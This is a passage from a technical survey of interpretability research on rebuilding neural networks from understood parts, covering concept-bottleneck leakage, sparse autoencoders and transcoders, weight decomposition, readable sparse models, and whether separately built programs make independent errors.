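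Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a concept with true value c and score ĉ, and a final answer y, the leakage is:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. The result is 0 if the score contains no more information about the answer than the true concept does. It would be 1 if the true concept contained no information about the answer and the score fully determined it. A companion measure makes the same comparison for the information one concept's score contains about another concept's score.

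One study found four main causes of leakage. Joint training can put too little weight on the concepts, and the format of a concept's score can hold more information than the concept needs. The final module can be too simple for the task, so the concept network does part of its work. The list of concepts can also leave out something the task requires, which increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model tested.

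Independent training removes the pressure to leak, because the concept network's training loss doesn't depend on how well the final module performs. If the scores are also rounded to yes or no, leakage in this sense disappears, because the threshold that removes small errors also removes the difference between 0.97 and 0.91. Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures were close to zero for models built this way.

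This matters for safety as well as accuracy. In an AI system where one module describes the world and another contains the goals, joint training may lead the world module to sort things into categories that reflect those goals, because that makes planning easier. If engineers then replaced the goal module, some of the old goals would remain in the world module.

But removing leakage doesn't guarantee that a module does its stated job. Margeloiu and colleagues used several methods to estimate which pixels affect a concept score, and found that the score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They caution that these methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, but the result has a plausible explanation. In the version of the bird data they used, all birds of one species have the same concept labels, so a module can get the wing pattern right by recognizing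 the species. Such a module would match every training label but fail on a bird with wings unusual for its species. If all 112 concept scores relied on this shortcut, misidentifying a bird's species would make many of them wrong at once.

### Fixing leakage

The simplest fix, independent training with yes-or-no concepts, works well only if the concepts cover the task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, reduced the bird task to 22 concepts. An independently trained model got 47.6% of species right, while a model with the 22 concepts plus a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers got 73.3%.

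Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should allow such leakage but control it, by limiting the side channel to what the named concepts lack and by adding a training penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts have their true values. With this penalty, correcting concepts by hand improved the answers even in the model with 500 unnamed numbers. That model's final module relied on much the same concepts as the independent model's. On average, 4.3 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in their random starting points.

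This is a good argument for a doctor or birdwatcher who wants help from an accurate model, since the alternative explains no more and is wrong far more often. It is weaker as a safety argument, because nobody specified what the 500 numbers should contain. The side channel is much like the small uninterpreted network that the rebuilding proposal allows as a compromise, and the gap between 47.6% and 73.3% shows how strong the pressure to add one can be.

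Correcting some of the concepts can do harm even if correcting all of them helps. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained bird models with 50 concepts and a side channel, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting every concept improved the predictions on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections. This is probably because the final module had learned to combine particular concept mistakes with particular values in the side channel, and a correction changes only the concept.

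Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept makes the answer worse. The share of correction orders with a harmful step fell to 51.4%, and the worst rise in error shrank by 92.6% on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78%. So the harm was common but mostly small, at least on these photographs. They also proved that the conditions Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed put no general limit on this harm, because a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting them while a correction does arbitrarily great harm.

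Improving one module can make the whole system worse if neighbouring modules have adapted to its old mistakes. Engineers seldom replace every module at the same time, so most corrections are partial.

Galliamov and colleagues tried to reduce leakage by penalizing concept scores for carrying information about the input while rewarding them for being useful for the answer. In the joint bird model, a standard leakage score fell from 4.69 to 2.00, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.6%. The drop in the leakage score is hard to interpret because Parisini and colleagues found the score unreliable and well above zero even for models that can't leak. In Galliamov and colleagues' own results, an independent model with yes-or-no concepts scores 3.77. Their better evidence is that, with the penalty, accuracy rose steadily as they corrected more groups of concepts, whereas the ordinary joint model's accuracy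 dipped partway through.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) instead spreads the concepts over a tree of smaller decisions, so that each answer depends only on the concepts along its path. The paper also explains why high accuracy is weak evidence that concepts match their names. With enough concepts in a single layer, a model can stay accurate even if the concepts are random directions in its internal data, because together they preserve nearly all the information in that data. With a tree, it takes far more random concepts to maintain the same accuracy.

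Low leakage can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage in four designs, and one had almost exactly zero because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts. A tester therefore has to check both that a concept score contains no extra information and that the final module uses it.

### Names and borders without targets

Concept bottlenecks give each concept its own training target, but neural module networks often had no separate target for each module. These systems break a question into steps and give each step to a small network. To answer "How many of the dogs are black?", one module should find the dogs, another should keep the black ones and a third should count them. Developers commonly trained all the modules together on the final answer and assumed that each performed the step it was named after.

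Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested that assumption in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), using questions about pairs of photographs and about passages of text. They found that a module's output often differed from what its name implied, even though the systems answered well. In the dog example, the "find dogs" module could select only the black dogs, leaving nothing for the color module to do. The count would still be right, but reusing the first module to count all dogs would give the wrong number.

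The researchers then trained the modules on correct answers for their own steps as well as for the final question. This made the modules much more faithful to their names and reduced accuracy only slightly. A counting module that could only add up the probabilities it received also had less room for hidden work than a flexible network did. This agrees with what Parisini and colleagues later found about score formats that hold more information than they need to.

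Another approach is to divide a network into clusters during training and hope that each takes on a recognizable job. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues measured how separate a layer's clusters are by the share of its summed squared weights that lies within clusters. With two clusters, random assignment gives a share of 0.5. In a network trained in the ordinary way to recognize objects in small photographs, even a method designed to find good clusters reached only about 0.6, so the clusters were still highly entangled.

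The researchers then rewarded separation during training. A small transformer learned a type of arithmetic perfectly with its clusters completely separated. In the photograph network, some clusters specialized. One could recognize trucks by itself, and the network couldn't recognize them without it. But clusters in the ordinary network also specialized, and the extra separation didn't make them specialize more. In the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, one cluster usually couldn't handle an example alone, with or without training for separation.

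Separation did shrink the circuits, the sets of connections responsible for a particular behavior, in the photograph network. Smaller circuits could be easier to interpret. But cutting the connections between clusters doesn't specify what each cluster should do, and these clusters didn't develop clearer roles on their own.

### Copying a network block by block

Training modules on targets from an existing network avoids the shortage of human labels. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) first trained a network on clean images and froze it. For each of six kinds of damage, including blur and inverted colors, they then trained a separate module to bring the network's internal representation of a damaged image closer to that of the clean one. The modules also learned from whether the frozen network then classified the image correctly,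 but no signal passed between modules.

The researchers tested the modules on 160 combinations of two to six kinds of damage, none of which had appeared in training. On three sets of images, the separately trained modules consistently did better than networks trained on all the single kinds of damage together. This is one of the clearer successes for separate training, but the researchers switched on the right modules for each test image, so the system didn't have to identify the damage. All the modules also depended on the same frozen network.

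NVIDIA, the chipmaker, has used a similar idea on a much larger scale. Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues described the method in *Puzzle* (2024). Its purpose is to make language models cheaper to run, and it has four stages:

1. For each block of a large parent model, train several cheaper blocks. Each receives the parent's own internal data and learns to reproduce what the parent's block would output. No block affects another, so all of this can happen in parallel.
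2. Put each new block into the parent, one at a time, and measure how much the parent's predictions change.
3. Choose the combination of blocks that should do the least damage within a given limit on speed and memory.
4. Train the assembled model as a whole to match the parent.

The team made a model with 51 billion weights from a Llama model with 70 billion. The new model ran about twice as fast and, after joint training on about 45 billion tokens of text, kept 98.4% of the parent's benchmark accuracy. Its benchmark scores were lower before joint training. NVIDIA used the method again for its Llama-Nemotron models in 2025, and again trained the assembled models jointly, partly to make the blocks work better together.

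Separately trained blocks may fit together badly because each one learned from the parent model's clean internal data, but in the assembled model its inputs contain errors from the earlier blocks. The layers of a quantized language model have the same problem.

The improvement from the joint stage is therefore only a rough measure of how much performance is lost through separate training. The new blocks are smaller than the old ones, so some of the loss would occur however they were trained. The joint stage also adds training, which could help even if the blocks already worked well together. To isolate the effect of separate training, one would have to train the same blocks jointly from the start on the same amount of data. The comparisons of independent and joint concept bottlenecks come closer to this, though on much smaller models.

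### Joint repair and the final distillation

Joint repair has few drawbacks for NVIDIA's purposes. Nobody specified what each block should do, so joint repair can't violate a specification, and the joint stage still rewards internal data that resembles the parent's. Joint repair is riskier in a system built for safety, because it can bring back the wheel module that reports headlamps as wheels.

Designers could keep each module's own target in place during the repair, as λ does in a joint concept bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and that very high values often made training fail. Repeating the original module tests afterwards wouldn't be enough, because two models with 99% concept accuracy can differ by 30 points when someone corrects their concepts. Designers would also have to correct or swap module outputs and check that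 the final answer changes as specified.

Such checks can also be part of training. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin Moreno and colleagues (2024) trained whole transformers to follow circuits specified in advance. Their method replaces an internal value with the one produced by a different input, and penalizes the model if its output doesn't change as the specified circuit's would. So parts trained jointly can still do what they were specified to do. But the right result of each swap could be calculated because these circuits were small programs with exactly known steps, and nobody can calculate it for every swap involving a concept like "wheel".

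The last step of the rebuilding proposal distills the assembly into one large network, which removes the modules. Even if the new network matches the assembly's outputs on all the training data, it may compute them in ways that the specification was meant to exclude. Distilled networks can also inherit traits from their teachers that nobody intended to pass on.

Designers can make distillation preserve more than the final answer. *Proto2Proto* (2022) distills networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with learned examples, called prototypes. It adds two penalties to ordinary distillation so that the smaller network learns this way of explaining answers as well as the answers themselves. Designers of a modular system could similarly train its distilled version to reproduce every module's report. That would restore a readable interface but also the risk of leakage, since one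 network would again be learning the reports and the final answer together.

Checking the distilled network against the slow assembly works well for inputs that someone already has reason to doubt, but it works less well for finding rare disagreements. If the distilled network gives a different output from the assembly on one input in 10,000, a check of 1,000 random inputs will miss the problem about 90% of the time. Running the assembly on every high-stakes decision would avoid this, but distillation would then save no computing on those decisions.

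## What is lost when parts of a trained network are replaced by understood ones?

Researchers can test how well they understand part of a trained network by replacing it with something they understand, such as a computer program, a simpler network or a person's judgement, and running the network again. If the network performs much as before, the replacement part probably does most of what mattered in the original part's work on the test inputs. The first experiment Barnes proposed, with people standing in for neurons in a vision network, is a test of this kind.

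In most of these tests, a replacement part is meant to do whatever the original part did. The researchers still have the original, so they can measure the module error exactly on any input and then see how that error affects the rest of the network.

Most of the tests use language models, which give every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At an average loss of 2.71, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 6.7%, and at 3.02 about 4.9%. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss (about 15 and 20 here). A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two models' probabilities for all tokens and is zero only if those probabilities are identical.

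All three usually measure average performance over many tokens, so a replacement part that caused one disaster in ten million tokens would hardly affect them.

### Features in place of neurons

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cars and dogs, so neurons make awkward parts to replace. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the data at one point inside a larger network. For each token, the data there is a list of numbers, x, often thousands long. The autoencoder approximates it as a sum:

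x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, that the autoencoder has learned, f is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant. There may be millions of features, but training allows only a few to be above zero for any one token, hence the term "sparse". Researchers hope that each feature then matches something people recognize, such as text in French or a mention of a dog.

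A transcoder does the same for a computation. It takes the same input as a block of the network and predicts the block's output using a few intermediate features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, group transcoders with other methods that replace a network's function, whereas autoencoders only reconstruct its data. A cross-layer transcoder is a version whose features can contribute to the output of several later layers.

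Both methods get their features by copying the original network, much as in blockwise distillation, rather than from a written description. People or language models name the features afterwards. So if a network runs well with an autoencoder in place, that is evidence for the list of features but not for their names. To test the names, someone would have to set each feature's value from its description alone.

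In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's internal activations. They then replaced the activations at a single point, about five sixths of the way through the network, with the autoencoder's output. The loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

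The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares its loss with the much higher loss that results when researchers set all the data at that point to zero. Suppose that zeroing raises the loss from 2 to 12. A score of 98.2% then means that the autoencoder raises it to 2.18. That 0.18 gap matters because loss falls very slowly late in training, so closing it can take most of the compute used to train the model. The 10% figure is more informative for the rebuilding proposal, which needs a new model that can compete with the old one.

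Larger autoencoders made smaller errors, but the best fit to the trend implied that some error would remain at any size. Larger language models also needed more features to reach the same accuracy.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic built a replacement model from cross-layer transcoders to trace how a language model arrived at particular answers. According to *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), these transcoders did better than raw neurons on measures of interpretability, although it is unsettled whether neurons are good enough. The Anthropic researchers also kept error terms, which add back whatever the transcoders get wrong on a given input. Without them, mistakes in early layers would change what later layers receive, and the researchers would be tracing a computation that the original model never performed.

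Error terms are useful for studying a network but don't suit a rebuilt one, because calculating them requires running the original network and they contain everything the features failed to capture. If the original had an undocumented response to a car dealer's logo, an error term could carry that response into the new network.

### Are the errors random?

Replacement errors did not behave like random noise in a 2024 test by Gurnee, an interpretability researcher, so much of the earlier arithmetic on uncorrelated errors may not apply to them. Gurnee replaced the data at one layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model, with an autoencoder's reconstruction, and measured the change in the model's predictions as KL divergence. Gurnee also shifted the original data by the same distance in a random direction. The autoencoder's errors changed the predictions between 2.2 and 4.5 times as much as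 the random shifts did.

The gap remained when Gurnee altered only one token, so related errors building up over many tokens do not fully explain it. Gurnee also found that errors tended to be unusually harmful on the same tokens at different layers. Each layer had its own autoencoder, so this is evidence against the errors of separate modules being independent.

Random noise may be too easy a comparison, though, because much of it probably falls in directions that have little effect on later layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) cites two follow-up studies that instead shifted the data along the difference between two real examples and found that the gap disappeared. This suggests that autoencoder errors, though more harmful than random noise, are about as harmful as other meaningful changes to the data.

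Engels and colleagues also measured how predictable the errors are in three models with between 2 and 9 billion weights. A linear formula applied to the original data predicted about half of the error itself and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly performed poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, so a vote between a large and a small autoencoder would do little to correct their shared mistakes.

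Predictable errors do have an advantage, because a system could estimate when a replacement part is likely to be wrong and request help. It could also subtract the predictable half of the error. But the formula that predicts this half is a large table of numbers that nobody has interpreted, so the correction would improve performance by adding back something people don't understand.

The other half of the error may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, the part that the formula couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the autoencoders grew, if the number of active features was fixed. A new autoencoder trained on only this part reconstructed the data less well and found features that were harder to interpret.

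### Replacing several layers at once

A rebuilt network would have replacement parts in every layer. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested this in a small four-layer language model by using transcoders to replace each layer's MLP, the block that processes each token's data separately. They trained some transcoders individually, with the rest of the model intact. They trained others together using the model's final predictions, and gave them either the original model's data or data that already contained the other transcoders' errors. The table shows how much each arrangement added to the loss.

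| Training | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99, with all four layers replaced |
| Together, on the original model's data | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5, on data with errors |
| Together, on data with errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2, on the original model's data |

Replacing four layers with separately trained transcoders raised the loss about 4.3 times as much as replacing one, comparing the low ends of the two ranges, and about 5.2 times as much comparing the high ends. For small errors, the rise in loss is roughly proportional to the squared error, so four errors of equal size should raise the loss four times as much as one if they are uncorrelated, and sixteen times as much if they are fully aligned. The measured ratios are much closer to the uncorrelated case. However, later layers may also have shrunk or magnified the errors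 they inherited, and we can't tell that effect apart from correlation using these figures.

In a standalone system, where every part receives its neighbours' errors, transcoders trained jointly on such data added as little as 0.32 to the loss, compared with at least 0.56 for separately trained ones. But they had learned to compensate for each other's mistakes instead of copying the original blocks, so they did much worse on clean data, which lacked those mistakes.

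This is some of the better evidence for separate training. The separately trained transcoders had lower best-case performance than the jointly trained ones, but they never did nearly as badly as the jointly trained ones did when conditions changed. Engineers who expect to correct or swap modules one by one might accept that tradeoff.

### Cutting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues, mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, developed a different method for the same 67-million-weight model, which they had trained on ordinary text. Their method cuts the original weights into simple pieces, so each piece is part of what the model actually uses to compute. An autoencoder or transcoder, by contrast, is a new network that imitates the old one.

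A layer of a network stores its weights in tables of numbers, called matrices. The method writes each matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, uvᵀ, detects one pattern (v) in its input and adds another pattern (u) to the output in proportion to how strongly v is present. Δ is whatever the pieces leave out, and training is meant to make it small. The model has 24 such matrices, apart from those that convert tokens to numbers and back. The method could use up to 38,912 pieces but needed only about 10,000.

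A second network then estimates how important each piece is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, 205 pieces had an importance above zero for a given token, about 2% of those in use. Many have recognizable functions. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and a third to words about time.

Calling a piece unimportant means claiming that the model would give the same output without it. The researchers trained the pieces and the importance scores so that the claim would hold for every combination of unimportant pieces, whether they are removed fully or partly. If a piece has importance g, a test may keep any fraction of it between g and 1, so a piece with importance 1 stays whole, while any amount of a piece with importance 0 may be removed.

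Requiring only that the model still works when all the unimportant pieces are removed together would be much easier, but this weaker test could miss pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece raises the score for "dog" and another lowers it by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, so the test could label both as unimportant, even though removing either one alone would change the answer. A method could even pass the test by inventing a separate piece for every training example. Each piece would produce the right output for its own example, but together they would explain nothing about how the model works.

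Nobody can test every combination of thousands of pieces, so the researchers trained with some removals chosen at random and others chosen by an adversary, a search program that looks for the most damaging ones.

The results depend heavily on which pieces remain:

| What remains of the weights | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every piece, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
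| Important pieces and a random fraction of each of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column uses the same measure as the GPT-4 test. An increase of only 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing almost 18% of the training compute, because the final improvements take so much compute. The 82% figure applies when every piece is kept. It shows that the pieces add up to almost the whole model, but not that a few of them explain what the model does with a particular token. With only the important pieces, the model performs as if it had been trained with about a tenth of the compute.

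That is still good compared with the GPT-4 autoencoder's 10%, because this method covers nearly the whole model, while the autoencoder replaced the data at a single point. But the two models differ greatly in size, and the comparison assumes that their developers used training compute about equally well.

The supposedly unimportant pieces also matter as a group. The loss was 2.84 with a random fraction of each still in place, but 2.94 or higher without any of them.

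### Average and worst combinations

With random removals, the KL divergence from the original model was about 0.24, in a test that altered only some of the matrices at a time. The adversary did far more damage, although it too could touch only the unimportant parts of the weights. The damage also grew quickly with the number of steps it had for its search:

| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
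| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

This model has a vocabulary of 50,277 tokens. If it gave them all the same probability, its divergence from the original would be at most 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,277). Its predictions at 160 steps were therefore much worse than uniform guessing.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain how parts that are harmless individually could do so much harm together. In a network that packs many functions into few neurons, every inactive function adds a little noise. Suppose 10,000 pieces each shift a score by 0.001, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, so the total is typically about 0.1. Removing pieces at random keeps the total about that small. But an adversary can remove every piece that pushes the score down and keep the roughly 5,000 that push it up, which raises the total to about 5.

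No piece has changed, and each error is as small as before. The average over random combinations was accurate, but it gave no information about a combination that someone had chosen for its effect.

The researchers don't think a good description has to survive every possible removal, because complete robustness would force them to list thousands of nearly inactive pieces for every token. To stop the adversary from exploiting noise in single inputs, they made it choose one set of removals for a whole batch of 128 passages. It still found a set that ruined the model's predictions across the batch, so the result can't be due to noise alone. The researchers suspect that much more robustness is achievable, and they list the lack of it as a limitation of their method.

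They suggest requiring robustness to the removals people will want to make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology. In the rebuilding proposal, the obvious example is deleting the parts that reason about the model's human supervisors. Engineers would choose these parts because they share a subject, so their effects may well be in the same direction. The effect of deleting them could lie anywhere between the random and the adversarial results, so engineers would have to test each deletion they planned.

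### Networks built to be readable

Parts might be easier to replace if the original network were less tangled. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task with everything else fixed at its average value. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with a similar loss.

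One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and the circuit for this task has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head (a component that moves information from earlier tokens to the current one) finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

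Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a bracket signal over all the text so far. From this description, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When they tested long lists, the model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

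So the description was exact enough to predict a failure that the researchers hadn't yet seen, which is what people who propose rebuilding networks this way hope for. But understanding each circuit took a researcher roughly a day of work, and the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely partly because those circuits looked simple. Some of the neurons also served other functions elsewhere in the training data.

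*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary models.

The main drawback is that sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt they will ever match the most capable models. It was also hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the data between them at every layer. They trained the pair to make the same predictions when the computation was split between the two models. If this worked at scale, engineers could swap in readable layers one at a time, but the results so far are preliminary.

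### Code in place of attention

In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried replacing attention heads in ordinary models with computer code. For each token, an attention head determines how much information to take from each earlier token. The researchers showed a language model examples of a head's behavior and asked it to write a Python program that would reproduce that behavior from the text alone. Generating fewer than 4,000 candidate programs for four models cost about $150.

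They then inserted the programs, starting with the heads the programs matched best. In the most favorable case they report, replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by an average of 16%, or about 0.15 in loss. Each program replaced only the part that determined which tokens the head attended to. The original weights still determined what information the head moved, so a replaced head was only partly readable.

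A small fall in performance can also mean that the replaced part wasn't doing much. To check this, Hayes and colleagues deleted the same heads instead. In GPT-2 and a 3-billion-weight Llama model, deletion did more harm than replacing the heads with programs. In TinyLlama, a smaller model, deletion did no more harm than replacement until about a quarter of the heads were affected. Using programs of the wrong kind did far more harm than deletion, and raised perplexity by more than 1,000% after only 5 to 10% of heads were replaced.

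The researchers also report that the models answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before with up to 30 or 40% of heads replaced. This is weak evidence because they used only 200 questions per test, and some models did slightly better after losing a few heads.

A much cruder replacement can work if the network keeps training afterwards. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaced some heads' decisions with their fixed average halfway through training and let the rest of the model continue to learn. Perplexity rose by only 0.77% with a quarter of the heads replaced, and by 2.49% with half. A fixed average doesn't respond to the text, so good performance after further training is weak evidence that anyone understood the part that was replaced.

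The percentage of parts that researchers have replaced is just as hard to interpret. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found that disabling a handful of carefully chosen neurons could cripple a language model, while disabling even the 1,000 most important neurons in its attention layers did little harm. Researchers could therefore successfully replace most of a model's parts and still not understand the few that everything else relies on.

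### How large should a part be?

Barnes's post describes a dilemma about how finely to divide a network. People can copy a part perfectly if it only computes whether two inputs are both active, but a list of a million such parts explains little. A part that "works out where the cars are" is easy to judge, but hard to describe precisely enough to copy without losing performance.

The small pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found are at the fine end of this range. A language model gave 10,000 of them labels of up to eight words, based on examples of text that activated them. Labels such as "fires on punctuation and symbols" help a reader navigate the pieces, but nobody could rebuild a piece from its label. Some labels are also wrong. Two pieces respond mainly to the position just after the start of the text, and the labelling method seems to have missed this.

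A function in a trained network can involve many more components than the ones researchers have identified. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) studied how models continue text that repeats an earlier passage. Researchers usually credit this skill to a few attention heads. Disabling the five heads that most clearly showed the expected behavior removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the skill, depending on the model. In one model, disabling a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads removed 97.1% of the skill, while disabling the same number of heads outside the group removed 2.9%. A specification for those 443 heads would have to cover this skill and everything else the heads do.

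The size of a transcoder's parts depends on how many features researchers allow. When Bushnaq and colleagues raised that number from about 4,000 to 32,000, 57% of the features in the smaller set had more than one counterpart in the larger one, as if a feature for dogs had split into features for terriers, hounds and sheepdogs. Their own method didn't split features this way, and used about the same number of pieces however many they allowed.

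They also proposed a way to group small pieces into larger parts, which makes the trade-off explicit. It looks for the grouping with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i matters, and rᵢ is the number of pieces in it. Whenever a group matters, a description has to identify it among the k groups, which takes log₂ k bits, and a reader then has to examine its rᵢ pieces. A larger α favors more, smaller groups. The formula doesn't determine what α should be, and the researchers didn't tune it carefully. The formula also measures only the length of a description, not whether people would understand the group or recognize it as dangerous.

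Even with these settings fixed, two runs of the same method can divide a network differently. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated theirs from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart. On a scale where identical patterns score 1, the average match was about 0.5, compared with 0.13 before training. Ordinary transcoders scored about 0.8. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, with limited training, autoencoders' reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the features from different runs are barely more alike than chance. A low error therefore doesn't show that researchers have found the network's own parts, and the network may not have a unique set of them.

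How a network is divided may not matter much for the rebuilding proposal, since two teams could divide it differently and both build something safe. It matters more for deletion, because the mechanism for reasoning about supervisors might be a single piece in one team's division and spread across fifty pieces in the other's.

### Concepts that people lack

All of this assumes that people can understand the parts they find. Some parts may have no name only because nobody has needed one. If a network distinguishes two kinds of tyre wear that mechanics have never named, people can look at examples, learn the difference and label new pictures. The procedure still works once someone adds a new word to the specification.

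The harder case is a concept that people can't apply even after studying it. Suppose a network predicts crashes from a combination of hundreds of small cues in the traffic, and nobody can learn to recognize the combination. Alignment researchers call this the ontology mismatch problem, because the network uses concepts that have no counterpart in human thought. The mismatch also makes it hard to get an honest account of what the network has worked out, since the account would have to be in human terms.

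It is hard to say how common such concepts are. Many of the features and pieces that researchers find have recognizable meanings, but the methods favor ones that are simple and rarely active. The errors that Engels and colleagues could neither predict nor turn into good features might contain such concepts, but they might also be noise, or ordinary concepts stored in a form that autoencoders handle badly.

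When designers can't express a concept from the old network, they can leave it out and accept worse performance, or keep that part of the network as a black box. They may also use the nearest human concept without noticing the difference. Suppose the old network had a category for vehicles that are about to move, and the designers took it for "car with a driver inside". People would label examples using that description, and the new module would learn it perfectly but miss every driverless taxi. Any other module whose specification used the same phrase would miss them too, so training the modules separately wouldn't make these errors independent.

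## Do separately trained models make independent errors?

Software engineers had a similar hope for N-version programming in the 1970s. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs every version and takes the majority answer. Engineers expected the teams to make independent mistakes, so some estimated the system's reliability by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

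### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that expectation in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar reflections, checked 15 geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results.

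The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same fault from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Each input produced 241 results, and a program failed on that input if any of them was wrong.

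Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities, so similar teaching at one university doesn't explain them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, so they got borderline cases wrong. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line.

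Voting still helped a lot. On average, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. But if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the vote would have failed on about one in a million. Some groups of three were also less reliable than some single programs.

The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the programs had been developed casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. They granted that one of those experiments may have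 used unusually hard inputs. The study that the critics cited as contrary evidence had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Programs can fail on the same inputs without sharing identical faults, and some in the 1986 experiment did so through faults that looked unrelated. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, also found that failures were not independent.

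Better development would probably have left fewer faults, as the critics argued, but the remaining faults would not necessarily have been independent. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and testing may mostly catch mistakes that only one programmer makes, leaving those that many programmers make. They had studied only one fairly small program, and they did not claim that N-version programming never works.

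### Why separate development isn't enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail on the same inputs even if their developers work in perfect isolation, because some inputs are harder than others.

Suppose two teams separately build wheel detectors. Nine tenths of the pictures show daylight, and neither detector gets those wrong. The rest show dusk, and each detector has a 50% chance of being wrong on each of them. Each detector is then wrong on 5% of all pictures. Both are wrong on a quarter of the dusk pictures, or 2.5% of all pictures. That is ten times the 0.25% we would expect if their errors were independent.

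Neither team copied the other, but if we know only that the first detector was wrong, we can infer that the picture shows dusk, and the chance that the second is wrong rises from 5% to 50%. If we already know that the picture shows dusk, learning that the first detector was wrong doesn't change the chance that the second is wrong.

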